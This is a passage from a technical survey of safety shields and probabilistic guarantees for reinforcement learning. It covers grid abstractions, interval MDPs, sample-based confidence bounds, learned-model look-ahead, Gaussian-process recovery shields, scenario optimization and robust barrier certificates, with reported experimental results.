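With 20 cells, the abstraction is worse than an ordinary barrier, but with 100 it is close to the truth, while raising the barrier's polynomial degree no longer helps. However, 100 cells per axis would mean a trillion cells in six dimensions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds shields on a grid and is therefore limited to a few continuous dimensions and a finite list of actions.

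Some systems have structure that reduces the number of probabilities to bound. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) assumes that the coordinates of the next state are independent of each other, given the current state and action. With ten cells along each of three axes, each cell and action then needs 30 probability bounds instead of 1,000, although the number of cells stays the same.

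### Shields for motion with jumps

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, as when a ball hits the ground and its velocity reverses. Lipschitz arguments fail at the jumps, but a grid of cells still works. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) use the example of a ball that loses 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres up. The safety requirement is that the ball never comes to rest.

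In their shield, cell $C$ leads to cell $C'$ under an action if the action can take some state in $C$ to some state in $C'$, regardless of probability. This gives a finite game of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues solved, and a winning strategy for the cells is provably safe for the ball.

Finding all the transitions is difficult because reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable in general. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate the motion from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it ends. This can miss transitions, which can make the shield unsafe, so the theorem no longer applies. With 900,000 cells and two points per dimension, they found an unsafe run. With four points per dimension, they found none in a million episodes of random play under the shield.

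A rigorous alternative to simulation is to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state. With the program JuliaReach, this took 41 hours on a grid of 3.6 million cells, while simulation with four points per dimension took 19 minutes. The rigorous method could not prove that any shield existed on the coarser grid.

The million safe episodes are good evidence that the shield protects the random player used in the tests, but a shield should also protect agents that behave differently. In another experiment, a shield for a voltage converter passed every test even though the program had missed some transitions when building it. That shield used two points per dimension on a coarse grid. With three or four points, the program found additional transitions, and no shield could then protect the starting state on that grid.

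When the shield is introduced also affects performance. In a task where a car must follow another as closely as is safe, an agent trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for an agent that received the shield only after training. The second agent's learned policy often relied on actions that the shield then blocked.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) implements the method as a tool. For the ball, the tool computes a shield with 1.43 million cells in under four minutes, then merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 regions. None of the 10,000 test runs was unsafe.

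A better choice of coordinates saves far more. If the grid uses the ball's mechanical energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells are enough, and the tool finds the shield in five seconds. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so coarse cells lose little information about it.

The tool samples random effects instead of covering them systematically, so it can miss rare ones. For the car with normally distributed gusts, the exact method would find no safe cell, since every cell has some chance of leading out of the lane. The sampling method might still return a shield if no simulated gust was large enough to push the car out. Such a shield could be useful, but it would not guarantee safety with certainty.

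### A shield for unknown dynamics

Reed and Lahijanian build their interval MDP without knowing the equations of motion. They fit a Gaussian-process model to recorded transitions and widen the probability intervals to cover the model's possible error. They assume bounded noise, limited roughness, independent data and a finite set of actions.

Their algorithm starts by allowing every action. It then computes the greatest risk that any policy could incur using the allowed actions under the worst-case probabilities, removes the actions whose risk reaches the threshold, and repeats with the remaining actions. When it stops, the risk from every verified state is below the threshold, even if the agent always picks the most dangerous allowed action. This avoids the flaw of shields that assume perfect caution after the current step, but it also makes the algorithm strict. In Heck and colleagues'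 example with two rooms, it would remove the fatal action from both rooms because it applies the threshold in each room separately.

The theorem covers policies that take the same action everywhere in a cell. A neural network's action usually depends on the exact position, but the argument extends to such networks because the bound holds even for the worst allowed action at every step.

In a task with two state variables and a tolerated risk of 5%, building the abstraction took about 16 minutes and computing the shield took less than a second. In a million simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the shielded system never violated its specification.

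The second test used a satellite that switches between 35 modes, such as pointing at the sun or photographing a target. Its model has six state variables, including battery power and wheel speed, and divides the state space into 51,450 cells, about six per axis on average. The computation took 17 hours. The specification required safety for only the next two steps, and the shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the cells. All 1,000 simulated satellites following a random policy failed without the shield, and all survived ten orbits with it.

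When the specification required the system to stay safe forever, the algorithm found no safe action in any cell. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the six variables omit too much. For example, the variables include the wheels' speed but not their direction of rotation.

### Estimating the probabilities from samples

If the states of the finite model are known but the transition probabilities are not, one can estimate them by trying each action many times. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such samples to build a shield that is safe with a stated confidence.

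Suppose $k$ of $N$ trials of an action lead to state $s'$. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the transition probability contains every value $p$ for which $k$ or more such outcomes and $k$ or fewer such outcomes each have probability at least $\tau/2$. The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least $1-\tau$. If there are $\psi$ possible transitions, all $\psi$ intervals contain their true probabilities with confidence at least $1-\psi\tau$.

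The icy ramp has three states and two actions, so at most 18 transitions, and an overall confidence of 95% requires $\tau=0.05/18\approx0.0028$. If 1,000 trials of steering are split evenly between the dock, the ramp and the pit, each interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.38. The robust Bellman update uses the worst distribution in the resulting set $\mathcal P(s,a)$:

$$(\mathcal B\beta)(s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }s\text{ is unsafe,}\\[2pt]\displaystyle\min_a\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s')&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

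If the dock is known to be safe, the worst distribution sends the robot to the pit with probability 0.379 and leaves it on the ramp with probability 0.332. The ramp's bound $x$ must satisfy $0.379+0.332x\le x$, so the smallest possible bound is about 0.57, compared with the true value of 0.5. With 20,000 trials, this bound drops to about 0.515. A point estimate would be too low in roughly half of all datasets, and a shield based on it could accept a risk above the limit.

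The shield then applies the budget rule from the previous section, except that the average new budget must not exceed the old one under any distribution in the set.

### Transitions that never appeared

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the dock is safe. Without it, even if the robot stays at the dock in all 1,000 trials there, the probability of sliding into the pit could still be up to 0.0066 per step. Over an infinite horizon, the worst-case risk at the dock is therefore 1, and no shield can guarantee a lower risk. More trials reduce the 0.0066 bound but never to zero, so the worst-case risk remains 1.

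Engineers can solve this problem by specifying which transitions are possible. Alternatively, they can assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. If $p_{\min}=0.01$, a hidden transition from the dock would have a probability of at least 0.01. After 1,000 trials, its probability can be at most 0.0066, so they can conclude at the stated confidence that no such transition exists. About 655 trials would have been enough, and $p_{\min}=0.001$ would require about ten times as many. Engineers have to choose $p_{\min}$ from knowledge of the system, because the data cannot confirm it.

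### Safe in infinite systems, optimal under a further condition

The safety theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also covers environments with infinitely many states, if a finite safety abstraction describes everything relevant to safety. For example, a delivery robot's earnings can grow without limit, but the shield can ignore them, just as the earlier shield ignored the coins in Pac-Man.

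The budget shield's guarantee about reward also extends to this setting, provided that the safety-relevant history determines the full history. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a customer will pay a bonus for fast delivery, and the robot can take a shortcut with a risk of 0.2. A policy that takes the shortcut only when there is a bonus has a total risk of 0.1. Because the abstraction leaves out the bonus, the shield assigns a budget of 0.1 whether or not there is one. The robot can then take the shortcut on only half of the trips with a bonus, even though the original policy was safe. This problem would not arise if the bonus depended only on the robot's route, because the safety-relevant history would then determine the bonus.

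The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action and an overall confidence of 95%. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety probability with small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields always met it, whether the possible transitions were known or only a minimum probability was known. They were overcautious with few samples, and in one version of Pac-Man no valid robust shield existed until there were enough samples. As the number of samples grew, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield with exact probabilities.

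Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to measure small risks. The main evidence for the robust shields is therefore the theorem. The failures of the point-estimate shields show that the problem also occurs in practice.

### Learning the shield on the job or from old records

Sampling every action in every state requires a simulator, because some of those actions are dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does not need a simulator that can start in any state. It assumes that the possible transitions are known, estimates their probabilities while the agent learns, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

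A cautious shield blocks actions that have been tried too rarely, so the agent never collects the data needed to show that they are safe. The method therefore lets the agent take a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield forbids it. As a result, there is no strict safety guarantee during training.

In a task where the agent is pulled towards a gravity well, the final policy failed in 3.9% of episodes with the standard version of the shield and in 99.2% without a shield. In an aircraft task, the shielded policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because the alternatives were less explored and looked riskier.

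In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, it allowed the dangerous road, and the agent failed in 40% of episodes. When the shield looked ahead 100 steps, the agent never failed.

Offline reinforcement learning uses only existing data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* computes intervals from a fixed dataset, again with known transitions. If every state has a sufficiently safe action, then, with the stated confidence, every allowed action leaves a sufficiently safe continuation. As before, this does not bound the total risk.

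The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the Clopper-Pearson method but gives much looser bounds for rare events. For an outcome that never occurred in 1,000 trials, with the same $\tau$ as before, its upper limit is 0.057 instead of 0.0066. Even so, the shield improved on two standard offline methods, especially when data was scarce. In a Pac-Man task with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of 1,000 repetitions with the shield earned more than the average repetition without it.

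### When the guarantee reaches the real system

A proof about the finite model also holds for the real machine if the machine's transition probabilities lie in the model's sets from every position in every cell, whatever happened before. Collecting more data does not ensure this.

If the unsteered car starts at random positions in the outer band, the fraction of runs in which it leaves the lane converges to the average probability over the band, about 0.008. For a car that starts at the edge of the lane, the true probability is 0.0228. More samples shrink the Clopper-Pearson interval around the average, so the interval eventually excludes the true probability at the edge.

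The interval must be widened by as much as the probability can vary within the cell. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* does this with known Lipschitz bounds, so its confidence intervals hold throughout each cell. A robust shield built on such intervals is safe for the continuous system, because the safety proof assumes only that the real probabilities stay inside the intervals. The theorem about reward does not carry over, because the exact positions cannot be recovered from a sequence of cells.

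Variables that the grid leaves out need the same care. *Uppaal Coshy* fixes them at their initial values during its simulations, which is harmless for a counter that only tracks cost. But if the grid omitted the wind in a model where gusts persist, the simulations would cover only the initial wind. Either the grid would have to include the wind, or the intervals would have to cover every possible value of it.

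## Inferring safety from data

Every guarantee so far has relied on something a person had to supply, such as equations of motion, a noise distribution, a list of possible transitions or a Lipschitz constant. Many real tasks come with none of these. A robot that steers by camera receives thousands of pixel values at a time, and nobody can write equations for how they change from one frame to the next. But its developers can run the robot, or a simulator of it, and record what happens.

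The fourth view is that developers should infer safety from such records and accept a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence. The best argument for this view is that the number of test runs needed to bound a policy's failure rate does not depend on the number of state variables, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially with that number.

### The risk of a run and the chance of a wrong inference

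Suppose the car steers back to the centre at every step ($u=-x/2$), but its developers know nothing about its dynamics or the wind. They start it at the centre 688 times, and each time it stays in its lane for ten steps. If the risk of leaving the lane were 1% per run, the probability of 688 safe runs would be $0.99^{688}\approx0.001$, and for a higher risk it would be lower still. The developers can therefore conclude with 99.9% confidence that the risk is below 1%. (It is actually about 0.06%.)

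This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, and it contains two probabilities. The 1% is the limit on the risk that gusts make a future run unsafe. The 0.1% left over from the 99.9% confidence is the chance that a car with a higher risk would have passed the test by luck. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes 1,375 safe runs, only twice as many. With the confidence kept at 99.9%, showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes 6,905 safe runs, and below 0.01% about 69,000.

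The confidence applies to one test of one policy. If developers test 1,000 policies that each have a 1% risk, with 688 runs for each, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 63%. Doubling the number of runs per policy reduces this chance to about 0.1%. But an agent that is still learning may change its policy every few steps, which leaves no time for such tests, so its shield has to evaluate actions one at a time.

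### Looking ahead in a learned model

Approximate model-based shielding infers safety by simulating the near future. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extended the method to continuous states and actions. The agent uses DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment from experience. The model compresses the camera images received so far into a short list of numbers, then predicts how this list will change and whether the agent will break a safety rule. The agent trains one policy to maximize reward and a backup policy to avoid violations.

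Before each action, the shield simulates $m$ possible futures of $n$ steps under the reward-seeking policy. If few enough of them contain a violation, the agent follows that policy for one step. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

The main theorem states when the simulated share of safe futures is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence $1-\delta$. It requires

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n^2}\ \text{ in every state.}$$

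$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over next states is from the true one. The second condition limits the model's error in any one-step probability to $\varepsilon/(2n)$, so the error over $n$ steps is at most $\varepsilon/2$. The other half of $\varepsilon$ covers the sampling error.

For the car with $n=10$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the shield needs about 4,200 simulated futures per decision. A model with the right noise must also predict the car's mean next position to within 1.25 millimetres everywhere in the state space. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and say that it may hold only once the agent has explored the entire state space. They add that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. But a working shield keeps the agent away from those states, so data about them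 are scarce. The theorem also does not guarantee safety after the backup policy takes over, because that policy is safe only if its training has succeeded.

In the first experiments, the reward-seeking policy kept steering the robot through a forbidden area and the shield kept braking, so the robot made no progress. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore added a penalty for predicted violations to the policy's training. They tested the method on three tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach goals without entering hazards. The table compares the simplest version of the penalty with a Lagrangian method that uses the same world model. Training lasted 1.5 million frames on the harder course and one million otherwise.

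| Task | Violations: shield | Violations: Lagrangian | Reward: shield | Reward: Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Simple robot, harder course | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Two-wheeled robot | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield cut violations by roughly half or more but lowered reward somewhat. Thousands of violations remained, so the experiments support the method as a way to reduce accidents but not as a safety guarantee.

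### A backup controller and Gaussian processes

A shield can rely less on learned parts if engineers provide a backup controller that they trust. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a simple linear controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while this controller is running. For a car, the invariant set might be all the safe places to stand still. A moving car is outside this set, but it is recoverable if it can brake to a stop before it hits anything.

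The dynamics are otherwise unknown, and the agent learns them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a normal distribution for the change in the state. The distribution is narrow near recorded data and wide far from them. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the state after that action and after each of up to $N$ further steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. Because the controller is linear, the shield can compute the ellipsoids with formulas, without simulation.

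If each permitted action leaves a chance of at most $\varepsilon_t$ that the recovery would fail, a run that starts in the invariant set has a total risk of at most $\sum_t\varepsilon_t$. The proof adds up these chances, so it holds for any learned policy. A second theorem links the ellipsoids to $\varepsilon_t$, assuming Lipschitz dynamics, a Gaussian process whose error bounds are correct with probability $1-\delta$, and predictions close enough to normal that only their means and covariances matter.

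The second theorem understates the risk that $\varepsilon_t$ allows. The shield makes each ellipsoid just wide enough that the state crosses a given straight boundary, at a given step, with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. A recovery can have many steps and several boundaries, and these probabilities add up. With 100 steps and two boundaries, $\varepsilon_t=0.0001$ allows a risk of up to 0.02 per recovery. Dividing $\varepsilon_t$ by 200 corrects this and makes the ellipsoids only about 30% wider, because the tails of a normal distribution are thin.

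The full version of the paper reports results for ten tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any task, and in seven tasks it earned or tied for the highest reward among the methods without violations. It violated the rules earlier in training, while the Gaussian process was still inaccurate. The table compares the shielded agent with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and the Lagrangian version of PPO on four tasks. Each cell gives the reward and, in brackets, the share of safe episodes.

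| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Obstacle near the route | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

CPO and PPO had neither a backup controller nor an invariant set, which made their problem harder. Two other shields, which were given the exact dynamics and ran without noise, also had no violations.

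The hopping robot has eleven state variables, far more than grid-based methods can handle. But the shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot earned its 1,000 points by standing upright for 1,000 steps. The result shows that the backup controller works but does not show that the agent could learn safely. The controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, so building it required knowledge of those dynamics near the resting position. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that finding large invariant sets for such robots is an open problem.

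### Learning the backup policy and following rules over time

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does not require a backup controller to be supplied, and it allows a larger class of rules called regular safety properties, whose violation a finite automaton can detect after finitely many steps. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one such rule is that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. As with the warehouse robot's charging rule, pairing the game's state with the automaton's state turns the rule into a set of states to avoid.

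The agent learns a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. Let $r(a)$ be this probability if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the backup policy afterwards. The shield permits $a$ if $r(a)<\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise uses the backup policy. The agent also learns to assign a value of zero to rejected actions, so it stops proposing them.

According to the paper's first theorem, the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$ if the tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$ and the backup policy's risk from the start is below $\varepsilon$. The proof omits the risk before the agent's first permitted action, so the bound can fail, for example with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two steps with a tolerance of 0.05 each. If every action in the first step has a 9% risk of failure, the shield rejects the agent's proposal, but the backup policy runs the same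 risk. In the second step, the shield may permit an action with a risk of 4.9% although a safe one exists. The total risk is $0.09+0.91\cdot0.049\approx0.135$. The theorem holds if the backup policy's initial risk and the tolerances add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The Gaussian-process shield avoids this problem because it starts in the invariant set, where the backup controller has no risk.

RECREG has three versions for finite MDPs, which differ in how they obtain $r(a)$:

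- If the transition probabilities are known, a program computes $r(a)$ exactly, and the guarantee holds from the first training step.
- If they are unknown, the agent estimates them from counts. An error of $\alpha$ in the one-step probabilities can become an error of $\alpha t$ after $t$ steps.
- Without any model, the agent learns $r(a)$ directly from experience. The estimates converge eventually, but no bound holds at any particular time.

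The last two versions look only $H$ steps ahead, so they rely on the assumption that every excessive risk shows up within $H$ steps. This assumption is plausible for a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen, but it would fail on the 100-step dangerous road of the previous section if the agent looked ahead only 75 steps. The version with counts also needs a lot of data. The number of visits it needs to each state-action pair is on the order of $(H/\varepsilon')^2$ times the number of states, where $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error in $r(a)$. With 100 states, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon'=0.01$, this is 100 million visits per pair, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

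RECREG usually reached the required safety probability on small tasks, and the exceptions were mainly in larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact version with the budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Both methods were given all the probabilities.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety, reward | Budget shield: safety, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
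| Bridge over lava | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
| Grid world with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.966 |

The two values below the requirement are within the reported error. RECREG earned more reward in every task, even though only the budget shield is proven to preserve the best safe reward. This is probably because an agent with a budget shield must choose a budget for every possible next state, which makes learning harder.

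For Seaquest, RECREG uses DreamerV3 to estimate $r(a)$ from simulated futures. It achieved higher reward than both the older look-ahead shield and a Lagrangian method, with a low rate of violations. The theorem gives no useful bound for these runs, because the shield tolerated a risk of 0.01 per step in episodes of up to 27,000 steps. That adds up to 270, and a bound has to be below 1 to be useful. An agent without any safety mechanism also had few violations of a rule that mostly coincided with good play.

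### Barriers fitted to sampled runs

Scenario optimization replaces a condition on all possible runs with the same condition on a finite sample of runs. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) uses it to assess a finished policy with a simulator that reports a cost at each step. The program runs the policy $N$ times and sets aside the $k$ runs whose total cost exceeds a threshold. It then fits a linear barrier function to the remaining runs, adjusting the function until states inside the barrier region lead to other states inside that region.

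The guarantee comes from a theorem by Campi and Garatti. If the barrier has $m$ adjustable numbers and

$$\binom{k+m-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta,$$

then with confidence $1-\beta$, a new run violates the cost limit with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The sum is the probability of seeing at most $k+m-1$ violations in $N$ runs when the true rate is $\varepsilon$. The factor in front pays for the freedom to choose which runs to discard.

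In the experiments, Singh and Easwaran compute $\varepsilon$ with a simpler formula:

$$\varepsilon=\frac1N\left(k+\ell+\sqrt{\ell^2+2k\ell}\right),\qquad \ell=\ln\frac1\beta.$$

With 10,000 runs, 100 of them over the limit, and 99.999% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.016. The formula for $\varepsilon$ is a standard bound for counting failures in independent runs. It does not include the fitted barrier, so counting the runs over the limit would give the same guarantee without one. The barrier shows where the runs within the limit go, but it doesn't prove that the system stays there, and the fitted regions partly overlap the unsafe ones.

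Singh and Easwaran applied the method to a well-trained and a poorly trained policy for each of three tasks. The proved probability of staying within the cost limit was 0.997 for the well-trained policy and 0.333 for the poorly trained one in navigation around an obstacle, 0.824 and 0.303 for a car in a valley, and 0.984 and 0.141 for a pole on a cart. At this confidence, 0.997 is about the highest probability that can be proved with 10,000 runs, even if none exceeds the limit. Staying within the limit is a weaker condition than staying safe, because a step in the unsafe region of the navigation task cost 10 and the limit was 20, so a run could spend two steps there and still count as safe. The paper does not compare the method with others.

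Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, also use the barriers to improve the policy. They compress camera images with a neural network and fit two barriers to the compressed states, one strict and one lenient, which come with a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The safety of states between the two barriers is uncertain, so the agent trains further from starting states that tend to lead to them.

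With 1,000 runs and a confidence parameter of 0.001, the further training narrowed the bounds from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 for a four-legged robot, and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 for a pole on a cart. The best competing method, which trains against adversarial disturbances, reached 0.09–0.24 and 0.10–0.19, respectively. Even the best upper bounds allow about one violation in six runs. The initial gaps of about 0.3 come mostly from the method rather than a lack of data, since an ordinary 99.9% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs among 1,000 is at most about 0.1 wide.

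The guarantees in both papers hold only if future runs follow the same distribution as the sampled ones. They no longer apply if the policy, starting position or wind changes, unless someone keeps testing the certificate after deployment.

### A budget shield without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the risk budget to environments without a known model. Its shield limits the expected discounted cost of a run instead of the probability of a violation. A critic network learns to estimate the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. If the agent's proposed actions would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to stay within the budget.

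If the critic's error is at most $\Delta$ for every state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs, the expected discounted cost exceeds the initial budget by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta=0.05$, this excess is 10, which equals the cost limit in four of the paper's six tasks. If only the first violation has a cost, and that cost is 1, the total cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when $\Delta$ is below 0.005.

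This safety bound also holds in random environments, but the proof that the shield preserves the best safe reward covers only deterministic ones. When the next state is random, ProSh adds the same spare amount everywhere, as in the car's budget, and this can exclude the best policy.

The tasks came from Safety Gymnasium, with three training runs each. ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training for two running robots with a speed limit, and after a short initial phase for two robots that had to circle inside a boundary. In two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, its average cost was roughly at or below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. Of the five competing methods, only PPO-Saute, which also tracks a remaining budget, was consistently safe, but it earned almost no reward in the tasks with hazards. The results are encouraging but don't confirm the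 bound, which depends on the critic's largest error anywhere in a continuous space.

### Small errors over long runs

The main objection to inferring safety step by step is that errors too small to notice in one step add up. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, a shield can allow an average risk of only 0.00001 per step. For the look-ahead shield, estimating risks this precisely with 99% confidence would take about 100 billion simulated futures per decision. If none of the futures contained a violation, about 460,000 would be enough to rule out a risk above 0.00001 in the model. But the model would also have to predict the car's mean position to within 0.25 micrometres.

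The Gaussian-process shield needs no simulation, and reducing its tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00001 makes the ellipsoids only about 15% wider. This relies on the predictions being normally distributed far out in the tails. Goodall and Belardinelli found them roughly normal in most of their tasks, but observing even a few events with a probability of 0.00001 would take hundreds of thousands of samples.

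If a run has no time limit, the tolerances must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. RECREG suggests $\varepsilon_t=6\varepsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this allows a risk of 0.006 in the first step but only 0.000000006 in the thousandth. If all actions carry a little risk, the backup policy soon chooses every action.

The chance of a wrong inference can also grow with the number of steps. When RECREG estimates its risks by simulation, the confidence guaranteed by its theorem falls by $2\delta$ at every step, so with $\delta=0.001$ it reaches zero after 500 steps. Exact calculation on the learned model avoids this, because the chance that the model is inaccurate is then counted only once.

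| Method | Quantity with a proved bound | What grows with the length of the run | Conditions in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead in a learned model | Risk over the next $n$ steps | Tolerated risk, sampling error and model error | Model accuracy not established in every state |
| Gaussian-process shield | Risk of a run | Tolerated risk | Not met early in training |
| RECREG | Risk of a run | Tolerated risk, and sampling error if it simulates | Exact version: known probabilities; Seaquest: no useful bound |
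| Scenario optimization | Chance that a run's cost exceeds a limit | Nothing, up to the tested length | Independent simulated runs of a fixed policy |
| ProSh | Expected discounted cost | Critic error, up to a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$ | Largest critic error not established |

The objection does not apply to methods that sample whole runs, because each test run already includes any errors that occur along the way. However, their guarantee covers only the tested policy and runs no longer than the test runs. The objection also does not apply to interval models learned from counts, because one confidence statement covers every step.

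A barrier certificate inferred from data can guarantee safety for unlimited time, with a stated confidence, if that confidence applies to the whole certificate. The method of Wu and colleagues gives such a guarantee. A certificate that is valid only in most states gives a much weaker one. Kong and colleagues' ten-variable certificate, for example, may fail in 0.013% of states. If a system landed in a randomly chosen state at each step, it would have up to a 12% chance of reaching one of those states within 1,000 steps.

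## When the real system differs from the model

Suppose the developers of the unsteered car measured the wind on calm days and estimated the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gusts as 0.25 metres, but the car now drives where $\sigma$ is 0.35 metres. For the barrier $B=x^4$, the largest expected growth per step, $c=3.6\,\sigma^4$, rises from 0.0141 to 0.0540. The bound on the ten-step risk from the centre therefore rises from about 0.14 to 0.54, while the true risk rises from below 0.005 to roughly 0.1.

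A tighter bound leaves less room for errors in the model. The old bound of 0.14 is still above the true risk only because it was so loose. The tighter bounds, 0.078 from the barrier $x^8$ and 0.015 from the finite model with narrower bands, are now too low.

Sceptics conclude that a proof is no more reliable than its model. Defenders reply that a single proof can cover many models, and that people can test its assumptions while the system runs.

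### Certificates for a set of systems

A robust certificate has to satisfy its drift condition for every system in a set $\mathcal P$:

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[B(x')\mid x]\le B(x)+c.$$

The barrier theorem then holds for the whole set, even if the system switches from one member to another at every step. If $\sigma$ can be anything up to 0.35, the car's robust bound with $B=x^4$ is 0.54. The drawback is that the bound is still 0.54 on calm days, when the ordinary certificate would give 0.14.

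Some uncertain quantities have no known probability distribution. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) describes a water tank with random monthly rainfall and a demand for water that is only known to lie between two limits. The paper models such systems as stochastic difference inclusions, in which the current state and the random input determine a set of possible next states, and an adversary picks one of them. The adversary would try to empty the tank by always picking the highest demand, or to make it overflow by always picking the lowest.

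The adversary in this model moves after the random input is known, which can make the bound much worse. Suppose a steering fault can shift the car by up to 0.1 metres per step in either direction. If the adversary must choose the direction before the gust, the growth limit for $B=x^2$ rises from 0.0625 to 0.076, and the ten-step bound from 0.625 to 0.76. If the adversary chooses after the gust, the fault can always push the same way as the gust, so the limit rises to 0.112 and the ten-step bound exceeds 1.

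The drift condition now contains the expected value of a maximum, which is often hard to compute. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan simplify it for concave barriers, whose graphs never dip below the straight line between any two of their points. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over the noise is at most its value at the average noise. If the set of next states also depends on the state and noise in a suitably convex way, checking the condition at the mean noise is enough. The risk is then at most $\delta/\Delta$ over any horizon, where $B$ is at most $\delta$ in initial states and above $\Delta$ in unsafe ones. The check uses only the mean of the noise, so a wrong variance does not affect it.

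In one example, an adversary can move a level up or down at each step by at most a random amount between 0 and 0.2. Levels above 20 are unsafe, and the tolerated risk over four steps is 25%. Adding up separate bounds for the four steps proves that starting levels up to 1 stay within this risk, and the concave argument extends this to 4.6. But the level can rise by at most 0.8 in four steps, so starting levels up to 19.2 carry no risk.

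The method also cannot be used for the car, because it requires a concave barrier. The car's barrier must be low at the centre and at least 1 beyond both edges, and no concave function has that shape. The method suits systems where the danger lies in only one direction, such as a tank that can overflow.

### Sets of noise distributions

Fochesato and colleagues' convex program, which designs a quadratic barrier and a linear policy together, has a robust version. Noise with mean zero affects a quadratic barrier's expected growth only through its covariance, so the robust program requires the drift condition to hold for every covariance within a chosen distance of the estimate. It is still convex. With a single variable, this distance is the difference between the standard deviations, so a radius of 0.1 around 0.25 covers standard deviations from 0.15 to 0.35. For the car with $B=x^2$, this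 raises the tighter of the two earlier ten-step bounds from 0.476 to 0.73.

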